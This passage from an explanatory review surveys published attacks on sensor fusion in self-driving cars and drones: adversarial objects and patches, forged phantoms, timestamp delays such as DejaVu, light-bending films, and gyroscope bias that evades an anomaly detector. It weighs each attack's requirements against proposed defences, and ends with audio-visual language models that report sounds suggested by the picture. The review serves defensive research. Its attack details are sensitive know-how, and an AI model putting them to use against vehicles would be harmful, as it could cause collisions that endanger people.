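If q is one in 100,000 and s is 0.9, the ratio for two detectors is about 9,000, almost the same as without attacks. For three detectors it is about 97,000, a tenth of what it would be without attacks. If s stays the same, adding detectors cannot raise the ratio above 1/(qs), or about 111,000.

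Adding a sensor can reduce s. The roof-mounted object stopped working when Zhu and colleagues added a radar, and deceiving the radar as well required a new kind of object. A new sensor's security value depends on how much harder it makes the deception, and therefore on whether one object can affect it together with the others. The ratio is also an average over all places. Where an attacker has prepared a successful forgery, agreement between sensors is almost no evidence that the object is real, because a real object would produce the same detections. The same applies when all the detectors agree that the road is empty.

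The two hiding attacks also show that agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than agreement between measurements. The LiDAR still recorded the surfaces of the altered cube and the boards, but the detection software failed to recognise an obstacle in the points. A simple program that brakes for any dense cluster of points above the road might have stopped the car in both cases. Neither study tested such a program, and it would probably cause more false alarms by braking for harmless objects.

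### What each attacker must know and control

| Attack | Knowledge | Control on the road | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered object (Cao and colleagues) | Both detectors' internals, calibration and recordings of the target road | The object's shape and its place in the lane | Full-size object with LiDAR alone; miniature object with both sensors |
| Boards (Zhu and colleagues) | All three detectors' internals, the scene and the target car's shape | The boards' positions and angles | Camera, LiDAR and radar on a moving car |
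| Forged phantom (Khan and Hasan) | Approximate calibration, but no detector internals | Two active signals that match in position and time | Edited recordings |

Most of the difficulty of the two hiding attacks is in the preparation, because the attacker needs the detectors' internal parameters, which carmakers generally keep secret. Both teams argue that an attacker could buy or rent the same car model and reverse-engineer its software, or choose a system with public code. Cao and colleagues' objects also had a 75% success rate against other detector pairs, which suggests that an approximate copy could be enough. But those pairs all came from Apollo and Autoware, and some shared a detector, so a company's private software could differ much more.

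Once the object is in place, the attacker needs no electronic timing. The attacker can also choose a favourable road, weather and target, and the attack has to work for only a few seconds. Zhu and colleagues' boards need more precise placement than a cone in the lane, but their road test suggests that ordinary drones are accurate enough.

The forged phantom requires less knowledge but far more control. Khan and colleagues estimate that the camera and LiDAR signals must coincide to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 20 m/s moves 1 m in 50 milliseconds, so the attacker must keep correcting both signals as the car approaches. The filters in automotive cameras block most infrared light. A stronger laser can get through but may saturate the image, while sunlight and haze weaken a faint one. The attacker must also predict when the LiDAR fires, which newer models make difficult.

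Keeping the two signals matched on a moving car is probably the hardest of these demands, and no study here has demonstrated it with real devices. Forging a radar signal as well would make it harder still. According to Zhu and colleagues, some active radar attacks require synchronisation to less than a billionth of a second, and in earlier experiments researchers wired the transmitter to the victim's radar or kept both stationary.

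## Attacks on one sensor that the fused model relies on too heavily

An attacker may not need to deceive several sensors at once, which is difficult. If a fused system follows one sensor even when another contradicts it, deceiving that sensor is enough. This tendency is called modality dominance, and it also occurs in language models that process video and sound. In mid-level fusion, it arises from training rather than from a written rule.

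### How one false feature spreads

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attack camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone. They explain why this can work with a small example. An image network produces the features a₁ and a₂, a LiDAR network produces b₁, b₂ and b₃, and each fused feature is a weighted sum:

c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃b₁ + w₄b₂ + w₅b₃.

If an attacker changes a₁ by Δ, c changes by w₁Δ, even though every LiDAR feature is still correct. Each fused feature has its own weights, so the error reaches every one where a₁ has a nonzero weight.

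A small weight doesn't guarantee a small effect, because Δ can be large. Suppose a detector's score is 0.2a + 0.8b, where a comes from the camera and b from the LiDAR, and a real car gives a = b = 1, for a score of 1. If the camera fails and a drops to 0, the score is still 0.8. But if an attacker can push a down to −2.5, the score falls to 0.3, even though the LiDAR feature is unchanged and has four times the weight. A Kalman filter with an outlier test would probably reject such an extreme value, but a weighted sum has no such test. Real networks have many layers that may limit extreme values, so only experiments can show how far an attacker can push a feature.

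The models that Cheng and colleagues attacked rely more on LiDAR than on cameras. One of them, BEVFusion-PKU, has a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.679 on the nuScenes dataset with both sensors, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.227 with cameras alone. mAP runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects with fewer false alarms. Random noise in the LiDAR data also did considerably more harm than random noise in the images.

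### Mapping the image, then attacking it

The attack has two stages. In the first, a program may alter the whole image but pays a penalty for every alteration. A mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, determines how much of a pattern p replaces the original image x:

x′ = (1 − M)x + Mp.

The program adjusts M and p to minimise

mean(score²) + λ · mean(M²),

where the scores are the model's confidence in the objects it detects and λ sets the size of the penalty. The LiDAR data stay unchanged. The mask keeps high values only where alterations lower the scores a lot, so it becomes a map of the image regions to which the model is sensitive.

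Cheng and colleagues call a model object-sensitive if the mask is on average more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise. Four of the six fusion models were object-sensitive. The other two, both called BEVFusion but developed by different teams, were globally sensitive, so even a patch of empty road could affect what they detected elsewhere.

In the second stage, the program optimises a printable patch for a fixed place, either on the road or on a target object. It projects the flat patch into each recorded image as the camera would see it, and varies the colours and brightness so the pattern does not depend on one exact view. Both stages use the model's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

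| Model | mAP without and with a patch on the road | Confidence in a target car without and with a patch on it |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
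| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The study's headline drop from 0.824 to 0.353 is the result for one model. The road patch had practically no effect on four of the six fusion models, but its effect on the others was severe. BEVFusion-PKU's precision for pedestrians fell from 0.99 to 0.24, although the patch did not touch them.

The patch on the target car worked against every model. It covered about a ninth of the car's rear and lowered the average confidence for the car below 0.3, the threshold for reporting an object. It barely affected the detection of other objects. Confidence for the car fell by 79% on average in the fusion models and by 90% in the camera-only model, so correct LiDAR data gave only slight protection.

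*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of camera-LiDAR detectors, found that fused models usually resist attacks on one sensor better than single-sensor models do. This is compatible with the later finding, because a fused model can be more robust than a camera-only detector and still fail to detect the car. The earlier study also covered a different task, drawing two-dimensional boxes around objects in the image.

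### Why some models were sensitive to the road

The cause appears to be the image network rather than the fusion step. Both globally sensitive models use a Swin Transformer, which combines information from distant parts of an image. Most of the object-sensitive models use a ResNet, whose filters each cover a few neighbouring pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive regions moved towards the objects. This controlled comparison covers only one model, but it suggests that a designer can remove the weakness to road patches without changing the fusion step. The patch on the car, however, worked against both kinds of network.

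These results also complicate the idea that each model has one dominant sensor. Cui and colleagues' altered cone affected BEVFusion mainly through the LiDAR data, but here a camera patch alone hid a car from both models called BEVFusion. The objects and the optimisation differed, so the sensor that matters most may depend on the object and the attack as well as on the model. Tests with random noise are also a poor guide to which sensor an attack can exploit. They correctly showed that LiDAR was more important in ordinary use, but the optimised patch defeated the models through the camera.

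### How close the patch must be

All the road-patch results in the table come from a single recording of a car waiting at a traffic light. The researchers optimised the patch on the first 245 frames and tested it on the next 245. They also optimised and tested the patch on the target car using one recording, split the same way. The tests show that a patch keeps working as traffic changes within a scene, but not that it would work at another intersection.

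The road patch works only at close range. In a separate test on BEVFusion-PKU with a larger patch, mAP fell by 59% when the patch was 9 m from the car, by 9% at 9.5 m and by almost nothing at 10 m. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a more distant patch covers too few pixels. But moving a patch on the ground from 9 m to 9.5 m shrinks its area in the image by only about 15%, so something else probably contributes to the sudden loss of effect. A moving car would usually have detected the pedestrians before it got close enough for the patch to work. The danger is greatest when a car is stopped or moving very slowly and someone steps out near the patch. By contrast, a one-metre patch on the target vehicle still worked at 15 m in simulation.

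To test the attack physically, the researchers printed the road patch and photographed three people standing near it on a closed road. In 30 recorded frames, they replaced the front camera's images with these photographs and kept the original LiDAR data, which showed pedestrians in similar positions. The model's average detection confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. No LiDAR scanned the actual scene, but this matters less for a flat print than for a solid object.

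### When the camera leads and the radar follows

Zhou and colleagues examined camera-radar fusion, in which the camera is the more important sensor. They corrupted either the front camera's images or the radar data in nuScenes recordings and left the other sensor's data intact. Of the five models they tested, RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each part of the scene.

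The eight camera perturbations were three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens held in front of the camera. The three radar perturbations falsified measured distances, added false points or removed real ones. A dirty lens could also cause some of these perturbations. None of them targeted a particular object or used a model's gradients, so a tailored attack could do more damage.

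The table shows how much mAP fell for the two detectors and how much the average distance error rose for the other three. Each change is relative to the clean result from the same set of experiments, because clean scores differed between the camera and radar tests.

| Model | Mild vertical motion blur | Strong vertical motion blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% false radar points added |
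|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (mAP) | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN (mAP) | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA (error) | +48% | +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN (error) | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

Zhou and colleagues write that the mildest motion blur raises the distance error by 251%, but that is the largest increase among the three models. Strong blur raised Cam&mmWave's average error from 2.0 m to 10.4 m.

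The detection losses may look moderate only because of the experimental setup. Under the strongest version of nearly every camera attack, both detectors lost about a quarter of their mAP and then levelled off. A nuScenes car has six cameras, and the researchers altered only the front one. The detectors probably found little in the front view and got most of their remaining score from the other five. If so, the 25% loss greatly understates the danger to a car driving forwards.

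Camera and radar perturbations have no common scale of strength, so part of the asymmetry could come from the settings chosen. But removing 70% of the radar points is a large perturbation on any scale, and the detectors lost only 3% of their mAP. Adding 10% false points slightly raised both detectors' scores, which suggests that very small changes in the table mean little.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how the models use radar. A camera image is dense, while radar returns few points. The detection models commonly propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. They also give doubtful points a low weight, so most false points have little influence. The distance-estimating models use radar measurements more directly, which fits their greater sensitivity to false distances. The researchers based this explanation on the models' designs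 and did not switch off the filtering to measure its effect.

If the explanation is right, the models resist radar attacks and fail under camera attacks because they use a radar point only when it matches a camera proposal. The radar therefore cannot reveal an object that the camera missed. The rule in the 2016 Tesla had the same drawback. The tests measured average performance, so they do not show whether an attacker could do more harm by changing only the few radar points that belong to one nearby car.

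### Stripes that change the measured distance

A stereo camera fuses two images of the same kind. It finds the same detail in both and calculates its distance from

Z = fB/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the two lenses, and d is how many pixels the detail shifts from one image to the other. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the attractions of the method: camera modules cost $30 to $80, and a stereo pair can produce 10 to 50 times as many distance measurements as a high-end LiDAR.

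Repeating patterns make the matching ambiguous. Suppose fB = 300 and a striped panel stands 15 m away, so the correct shift is 20 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 15 or 25 pixels also lines them up. A 15-pixel shift puts the panel at 20 m, and a 25-pixel shift puts it at 12 m.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) uses this ambiguity to control the estimated distance of a real obstacle. On one commercial stereo camera, the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. A half-second attack on a real vehicle triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system, and the attack also worked in simulation at up to 40 km/h. It does not need to be optimised against a neural network. *DepthVanish* had found that computer-optimised repeated textures worked poorly once printed, unless regular gaps separated them.

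The systems they tested included two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks and SGM-DDC, which fuses stereo images with LiDAR data. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the same basic weakness appeared across the sensors, algorithms and AI models. Adding LiDAR data therefore does not by itself remove the ambiguity. But the ZED2 figures come from a stereo camera alone, so they do not indicate how far LiDAR points would limit the error. That should depend on whether enough points fall on the striped surface and whether the software lets a measured distance override an apparently good match between the images. The article adds that ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

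A second camera adds little redundancy here because the distance calculation needs both images. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows this with another commercial stereo camera. Scratched glass over one lens corrupted the estimated distance, even though the other lens had a clear view.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and propose using the similarity scores that a matching algorithm computes for each possible shift. On an ordinary surface, one shift should score clearly best, while on stripes several score almost equally well. The software can detect this and suppress the false distance. For neural networks, they modified the models. The approach deals with the cause of the error, so it should also help with fences. But if the software only discards an ambiguous distance, the car still needs another source for the correct one, and an attacker could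 use stripes to create a gap in its measurements.

### The sensor that has to dominate

Whether a false reading causes harm depends on which sensor dominates the fusion in a particular car. In their survey, Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues write out each published attack as a chain from sensor to collision, with a condition on each link. Removing LiDAR points works only if LiDAR dominates the fusion. Creating a false object by disturbing a camera with sound works only if the camera dominates, and altering a radar's distance readings works only if the radar does. Many attacks with printed patches work only if the car uses no other sensor for the task.

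No car can meet all these conditions for the same decision, so a long list of successful attacks on single sensors overstates the number of ways to attack any one car. It is also often unclear which of the conditions a given car meets. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the survey, the original researchers had tested only four under sensor fusion.

The conditions reflect the judgement of experts who read the papers and treated dominance as a fixed property of the system. Measurements suggest that dominance can change. FusionRipper waited for moments when GPS could outweigh the LiDAR, and Cheng and colleagues made the less important sensor decisive by optimising its input. An engineer who knows which sensor usually dominates therefore cannot conclude that attacks on the others are harmless.

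### Weighting sensors by their reliability

The obvious remedy is to reduce a sensor's influence when it becomes unreliable. Zhou and colleagues outline such a system but did not build or test it. It would estimate the uncertainty of each sensor's data and combine the features as

F = w_camera F_camera + w_radar F_radar, with w_camera + w_radar = 1.

The weights could vary across the scene, so that a smear on one part of the lens would not reduce the weight given to the whole image. If one sensor became useless, the system would switch to a separate path that relies mainly on the other.

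This should work well against the perturbations in their own study. Blur is visible in the image itself, so software can detect it without knowing what the scene contains. Deliberate deception is harder, because, as the researchers acknowledge, an attacked sensor can remain highly confident. They therefore add a comparison between the sensors, which for distances is approximately

e = |d_camera − d_radar| / (σ_camera + σ_radar),

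where each σ is the uncertainty of one estimate. Suppose a radar correctly places a car at 15 m with an uncertainty of 1 m, while a deceived camera places it at 30 m with a stated uncertainty of 0.5 m. Then e = 10, a clear warning, but it would also be 10 if the camera were right and the radar wrong. If the system then weights the two by inverse variance, the camera gets 80% of the weight and the car appears to be 27 m away. If the deception had raised the camera's uncertainty to 10 m, the camera would get only 1%. The scheme therefore makes the attack harder, since the attacker must produce a reading that is both false and confident, but it rewards an attacker who can do so.

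An attacker could also degrade the sensor that is working properly. In the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, false radar points do little harm because the models rely mainly on the camera. Under reliability weighting, an attacker could blur the camera, wait for the system to shift weight to the radar, and then supply the false points. The blur would only have to look like a fault. The remedy would thus remove the reliance on the camera that protects these models from radar attacks. Zhou and colleagues perturbed one sensor at a time, so they did not measure this combination.

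Weather could make a fused model rely more heavily on one sensor, which an attacker could then exploit. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* cites tests in which the share of valid data in fog fell to 20% for LiDAR but stayed at 70% for a stereo camera. A system that weights its sensors correctly would rely more on the stereo camera in fog, so it would have less protection if a repeating pattern misled the camera.

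Zhou and colleagues suggest deciding which of two conflicting sensors is wrong by predicting the current scene from earlier fused data and distrusting the sensor that differs more from the prediction. This should expose a sudden attack, but a gradual one could corrupt the prediction first and make the unattacked sensor look faulty. FusionRipper exploited the same take-over effect in Apollo's positioning filter.

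Training can also reduce dependence on one sensor, but it has limits too. Wang, Caesar and colleagues designed a detector called UniBEV to work with camera and LiDAR together or with either alone. This prepares it for a missing sensor, which is easier to handle than a misleading one because the system can know that the data are absent. Models can also be trained on attacked examples, but Wang, Wu and colleagues found that doing so with attacks on only one sensor often made the fused model less robust. Other researchers have sought mathematical guarantees for fused detectors, but these guarantees hold only for attacks within stated limits.

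## Sensors put out of step in time or direction

All the attacks described so far give at least one sensor something false to measure. Fusion can also fail when every measurement is genuine, because it needs data from the same moment and a correct record of where each sensor points. An attacker can therefore create a conflict by disrupting only the timing or the alignment.

A car driving at 20 m/s covers 2 m in 100 milliseconds. If its LiDAR data are 100 milliseconds old and the software treats them as current, a parked car 20 m ahead appears to be 22 m ahead. An oncoming car at the same speed appears 4 m too far away. If the car is also turning at 20° per second, the delay shifts the apparent direction of objects by 2°.

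### Old data with a new timestamp

Camera images and LiDAR scans travel through the car's network as separate messages, each with a timestamp. A synchronising program pairs messages whose timestamps are close together. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes a test network where the gap allowed is typically 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, even a legitimate pair can therefore be misaligned by up to 2 m. Software can correct for a known time difference, but only if the timestamps are accurate.

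The DejaVu attack makes the timestamp differ from the moment of capture. The attacker can either alter timestamps in transit or disrupt the protocol that synchronizes the sensors' clocks, so that a sensor attaches the wrong time to its own data. A digital signature covering both the image and its timestamp would expose the first kind of tampering but not the second, because the sensor would sign the wrong time itself.

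Both routes require access to the in-vehicle network. Shahriar and colleagues assume that the attacker gets it through a physical port, a flaw in a connected system such as the infotainment unit, or a malicious component from a supplier. Such access is hard to get, and an attacker who has it may have other ways to do harm. But the attacker needs no knowledge of the perception model and does not have to decrypt the sensor data.

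The researchers tested timestamp tampering on a small automotive network that replayed recorded data. After six normal LiDAR messages, they added five seconds to the timestamps of the next eleven. The LiDAR data were still current, but the synchronising program paired them with camera images from a different moment. This confirms that altered timestamps can cause such a mismatch. A jump of five seconds should be easy to catch by comparing each timestamp with the receiving computer's clock, but an offset of 100 milliseconds would be harder to distinguish from ordinary network delays.

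### What one late frame does to detection

Shahriar and colleagues measured the effect on perception by delaying recorded data by up to five frames and running existing models on it. They tested MVXNet, an early-fusion detector, on KITTI recordings and BEVFusion on nuScenes. The table gives each model's average precision when only the LiDAR data are late.

| Model and object | No delay | LiDAR one frame late |
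|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 0.841 | 0.097 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 0.876 | 0.342 |
| MVXNet, cyclists | 0.732 | 0.329 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 0.888 | 0.305 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 0.881 | 0.572 |
| BEVFusion, motorcycles | 0.759 | 0.466 |

A late camera had almost no effect on MVXNet, and a delay of one frame cost BEVFusion only 7.4% of its precision for cars.

The headline result, a loss of 88.5% for cars in MVXNet, does not mean that the model stopped seeing nearly nine cars in ten. The score counts a detection only if its box overlaps the real one sufficiently, and KITTI's usual threshold for cars is 0.7. If a detector places a 4 m car s metres too far along its length, the overlap is

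(4 − s)/(4 + s),

which falls below 0.7 once s exceeds about 0.71 m. KITTI contains ten frames a second, so at 10 m/s a delay of one frame shifts parked cars by 1 m. Under that threshold, all of them would count as missed. In an example with LiDAR data five frames late, the boxes did move towards the objects' past positions, although the model also lost some objects altogether. An error of 1 m matters a great deal when a cyclist is next to the car and much less when the obstacle is 40 m away.

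MVXNet thus seems to behave much like a LiDAR detector with a lag. The current camera image did not correct the positions, and delaying the camera too made no further difference.

More surprisingly, BEVFusion detected cars better when its sensors conflicted than when both were equally late. Its precision for cars was 0.305 with only the LiDAR late, but 0.096 with both sensors one frame late. Data from two equally late sensors still match, so the drop to 0.096 comes from an outdated scene rather than a conflict. When only the LiDAR was late, the current camera image must have allowed the model to make many detections it would otherwise have missed.

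Shahriar and colleagues specify these delays in frames, which makes the two models hard to compare. nuScenes has labels only twice a second, so if they counted labelled frames, a one-frame delay there lasts half a second. That would also help explain why longer LiDAR delays barely lowered BEVFusion's scores any further.

### Why tracking may depend on the camera

A tracker has to decide which objects in the new frame are the ones it was already following. The usual score, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), penalises mistaken identities as well as detection errors:

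MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / real objects.

In MMF-JDT, a model that detects and tracks objects jointly, a camera delay of three frames reduced this score by 73% for cars in KITTI. Identity switches also rose sharply.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking depends more on telling objects apart than on exact 3D boxes, and that image texture is more useful for this than a sparse point cloud. A silver car and a red car of the same model produce similar LiDAR points but very different pixels. If the image is late, the software may match a car's LiDAR points with pixels from the wall behind it or from the next car. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately and examined only one tracking model.

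They also compared constant delays with random ones. MOTA fell by only 1.4% when both sensors were late by the same five frames, but by 60.5% when each frame had its own random delay of up to five frames. Random delays scramble the order of events. If frames 10, 11 and 12 have delays of 0, 3 and 1, the tracker receives the scenes from moments 10, 8 and 11, so a car moving steadily forwards appears to jump back and then forwards.

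The 1.4% loss is small enough to cast doubt on the scoring. Five KITTI frames last half a second, in which a car driving at 10 m/s gets 5 m closer to parked cars ahead. Comparing the tracker's output with the current scene should have shown a much larger loss. The tracking test apparently did not penalise outdated positions as the detection tests did, which may explain part of the contrast between LiDAR-dependent detection and camera-dependent tracking.

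### From late data to a collision

Shahriar and colleagues also tested Autoware end to end in a driving simulator with a detailed map of a Tokyo district, and the tests produced collisions and false braking. In one case, delayed but otherwise valid LiDAR data made the car's position estimate drift. The planning software relied on the false position, and the car hit the kerb. Late data can also cause false braking because a pedestrian who has already left the lane still appears to be in it.

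These tests are better evidence of danger than the precision scores because they show what happens when the car acts on the data. They are weaker evidence about fusion, since the Autoware configuration detects objects primarily with LiDAR. The failures therefore show how an outdated point cloud affects a car that relies on it.

### Checking that two streams keep time

Timestamps cannot reveal the attack if the attacker controls them, so the 2025 version of the paper proposes a detector, AION, that compares the content of the streams. A neural network converts each image and each LiDAR scan to a list of 256 numbers. The researchers train it to produce similar lists for data from the same moment and dissimilar lists for data from different moments. Similarity has a maximum of 1. The penalty for similarity between different moments has the weight

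λ = tanh(|i − j|/3),

where i and j are the frame numbers. The weight is 0.32 for neighbouring frames and 0.76 for frames three apart, because a scene changes little in one frame and the network should not have to treat neighbours as unrelated.

In use, AION compares the last five images with the last five LiDAR scans, producing a table of 25 similarity scores. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then finds the path between opposite corners of the table with the highest total similarity. If the sensors are in step, the best matches lie on the diagonal. The anomaly score is 5 minus the path's total.

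A perfect network would give a similarity of 1 to two frames from the same moment and 0 to any other pair. When the sensors are in step, the similarities along the path add up to 5 and the anomaly score is 0. If the LiDAR is one frame late, only four matching pairs remain in the table and the score rises to 1. But if the car is crawling in traffic and neighbouring frames have a similarity of 0.9, the same delay raises the score by only 0.1. Small delays are therefore hardest to detect when the scene barely changes, which is also when they do the least harm.

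The researchers report an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 to 0.97 on nuScenes and 0.92 to 0.98 on KITTI. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked window gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. It does not measure how often the alarm would sound in normal driving. At ten comparisons a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 360 false alarms an hour, so a practical system would need several suspicious windows in a row before sounding the alarm.

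An attacker who delays every sensor equally could avoid AION, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge, because the streams still match each other. In their example, the similarities look like those of a car standing still. The researchers suggest adding inertial measurements or other data from the car as an outside reference. But an inertial unit measures changes in motion, so on a straight road at constant speed it would provide little evidence that the scene is outdated. The delay would become detectable when the car brakes and the delayed scene keeps approaching at full speed.

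### Fast and slow sensors

Some sensors are out of step by design. The drone autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot stabilise the aircraft with a fast inertial unit and estimate its position with slower satellite readings. Han and Kim (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026) exploit that gap by adding a false bias to the gyroscope, which measures rotation. The drone reacts immediately, but the error does not appear in the position estimate until the satellite readings register the movement. A drone that leans by one degree accelerates sideways at about 0.17 m/s² and moves only 9 cm in the first second, too little for ordinary satellite positioning to detect.

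Han and Kim trained an attack program that tracks the drone from outside and adjusts the bias. It steered drones into a target area with a 10 m radius in more than 85% of attempts, evaded an anomaly detector and worked on real drones. Unlike DejaVu, this attack falsifies a measurement, but it relies on the delay before the other sensor's data contradict that measurement.

### A film that turns the view

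A sensor's position and angle can go wrong, just as its clock can. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich showed this in August 2026 with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. USENIX lists their study as the best paper of its vehicle-security symposium. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that an attacker has to place the film on the sensor itself, but that cameras and LiDARs are accessible from outside the car.

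With a shift of 20°, an object 20 m straight ahead appears 6.8 m to one side. The researchers tested the attack in simulation, in the laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. Shifts of that size seriously impaired the car's ability to estimate its motion from LiDAR scans and find lane lines with a camera, and could send it into the opposite lane. The object detectors put objects in the wrong places, but their confidence barely changed. A system that gives a sensor less weight only when detection confidence drops would therefore get almost no warning.

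Both tasks use a single sensor, and the abstract reports no result for a fused system, but simple geometry suggests what would happen in one. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide at 20 m spans 90 pixels, while a 20° shift moves it about 364 pixels. If the film covers only the camera, a late-fusion system would find no overlap between the two detections and treat them as different objects. The system would then report a phantom beside the real vehicle under the "either" rule, or neither of them under the "both" rule.

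A weaker film would be less noticeable. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the boxes still match if the shift is at most a third of their width, which is 30 pixels or 1.7° in this example. The system would then treat the two boxes as one object, even with their positions up to 0.6 m apart. If the attacker covered both sensors with films of the same angle, their outputs would match at any shift, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

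### When recalibration follows the attacker

Fusion software projects LiDAR points into the image using a stored calibration, which the film makes wrong without changing the stored values. Re-estimating the calibration while driving can correct for a bent bracket, but it may not correct for the film, because comparing a camera with a LiDAR shows only the angle between them, not which sensor is wrong. Software that adjusts the camera to match the LiDAR cancels the attack if the film is on the camera. If the film is on the LiDAR, the same adjustment makes the correct camera wrong too, and both sensors then place everything 20° off.

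Late data can also mislead such software. In the turn at 20° per second, a camera 100 milliseconds late looks like a camera mounted 2° askew. If the software corrects for 2°, the error disappears for the rest of the turn, but it returns as 2° on the next straight road and grows to 4° when the car turns equally fast the other way. Checking the alignment only while the car and its surroundings are still would avoid this mistake, because a delay then has no effect on the picture.

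Calipari and colleagues propose detecting the film by the physical traces it leaves in the sensor data and by testing whether the scene makes sense. The car's body could also serve as a reference. If the edge of the bonnet is visible through the film, it should appear in the wrong part of the image, which would identify the camera as the faulty sensor without comparing it with the LiDAR.

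## Which sense audio-visual models follow when picture and sound conflict

People's senses also influence one another. In the McGurk effect, a person who hears the syllable "ba" while watching a face pronounce "ga" often perceives "da", which is in neither the sound nor the picture. *Can Sound Replace Vision in LLaVA With Token Substitution?* (2025) cites it as an early demonstration that visual cues can alter what people hear. But someone who watches a dog while an engine revs can usually say which they saw and which they heard. Audio-visual language models often fail to do this and instead name the sound the picture suggests.

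### From frames and sound to one sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words represented as lists of numbers. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to add pictures and sound. One network cuts each video frame into patches and converts each patch to numbers. Another does the same with a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's frequencies over time. Small connecting networks then convert both into the format of the text tokens. The language model receives a single sequence of picture, sound and text tokens, often with picture and sound interleaved.

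The model writes its answer one token at a time. In each layer, a step called attention gives every earlier token i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The model then mixes the information from all the tokens in these proportions. With only two tokens, a picture token with a score of 2 and a sound token with a score of 0, the mix would be 88% picture and 12% sound.

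The model learns how to compute these scores during training, and no explicit rule checks whether picture and sound agree or chooses between them. The same is true of mid-level fusion in driving models. Training on ordinary videos also does little to teach such a check, because a dog that appears to be barking usually is, and the model can predict the sound from the picture most of the time.

### Sounds that the recording does not contain

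In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) muted individual instruments in 39 videos of several instruments playing together, then asked models 73 questions about whether the muted instrument could be heard. The prompt warned that the video had a muted instrument. Three open models, Video-LLaMA2-7B, Baichuan-Omni-7B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answered 3%, 5% and 10% of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 29% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68%.

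The correct answer was always "no", so a model that says yes to everything would score zero even if it heard the sound correctly. Questions about the instruments that were still playing would have revealed this bias, but the test included none. The researchers' other test avoids this problem. They replaced the soundtracks of 20 videos with wind, birdsong, rain, an electric drill or thunder, and asked models to describe what they saw and heard. On a scale from 0 to 5, an AI judge gave the descriptions of the picture 3.9 to 4.8 and those of the sound only 0.9 to 2.8. The researchers give no scores for the original soundtracks, so some of that gap may come from poor recognition of environmental sounds.

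*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on original and altered clips of falls, crashes and breaking objects, which create a strong expectation of a particular sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly reported sound in every original clip but recognised the silence in only 13% of the muted ones. Its average of 57% was close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so its answers barely distinguished sound from silence. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni scored 95% on the originals and 0% on the muted clips. Gemini also accepted 94% of the original soundtracks as matching the picture but detected only 18% of the swapped ones.

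Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at noticing one missing instrument than its successor was at noticing total silence. The warning in the earlier prompt may explain this, but the videos and questions also differed, and neither study compared results with and without a warning.

### Two questions about the same clip

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) built *MMA-Bench*, a benchmark with separate questions about picture and sound. They started with 20,371 clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips labelled by sound. They removed ambiguous categories, used Qwen2.5-Omni to find clips in which a visible object makes the only distinct sound, and checked the remaining clips by hand. For each of the 658 clips left, they made a conflicting copy with a soundtrack from another category. One copy, for example, might show a church bell but play the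 sound of a barking dog.

Each clip comes with two multiple-choice questions, one about the picture's category and one about the sound's. When the picture and sound conflict, the correct answers differ, so a model cannot get both right using only one sense. Because the questions are multiple-choice, a tendency to answer yes does not affect the score.

| Model | Picture question: matching → conflicting | Sound question: matching → conflicting |
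|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% → 95% | 60% → 25% |
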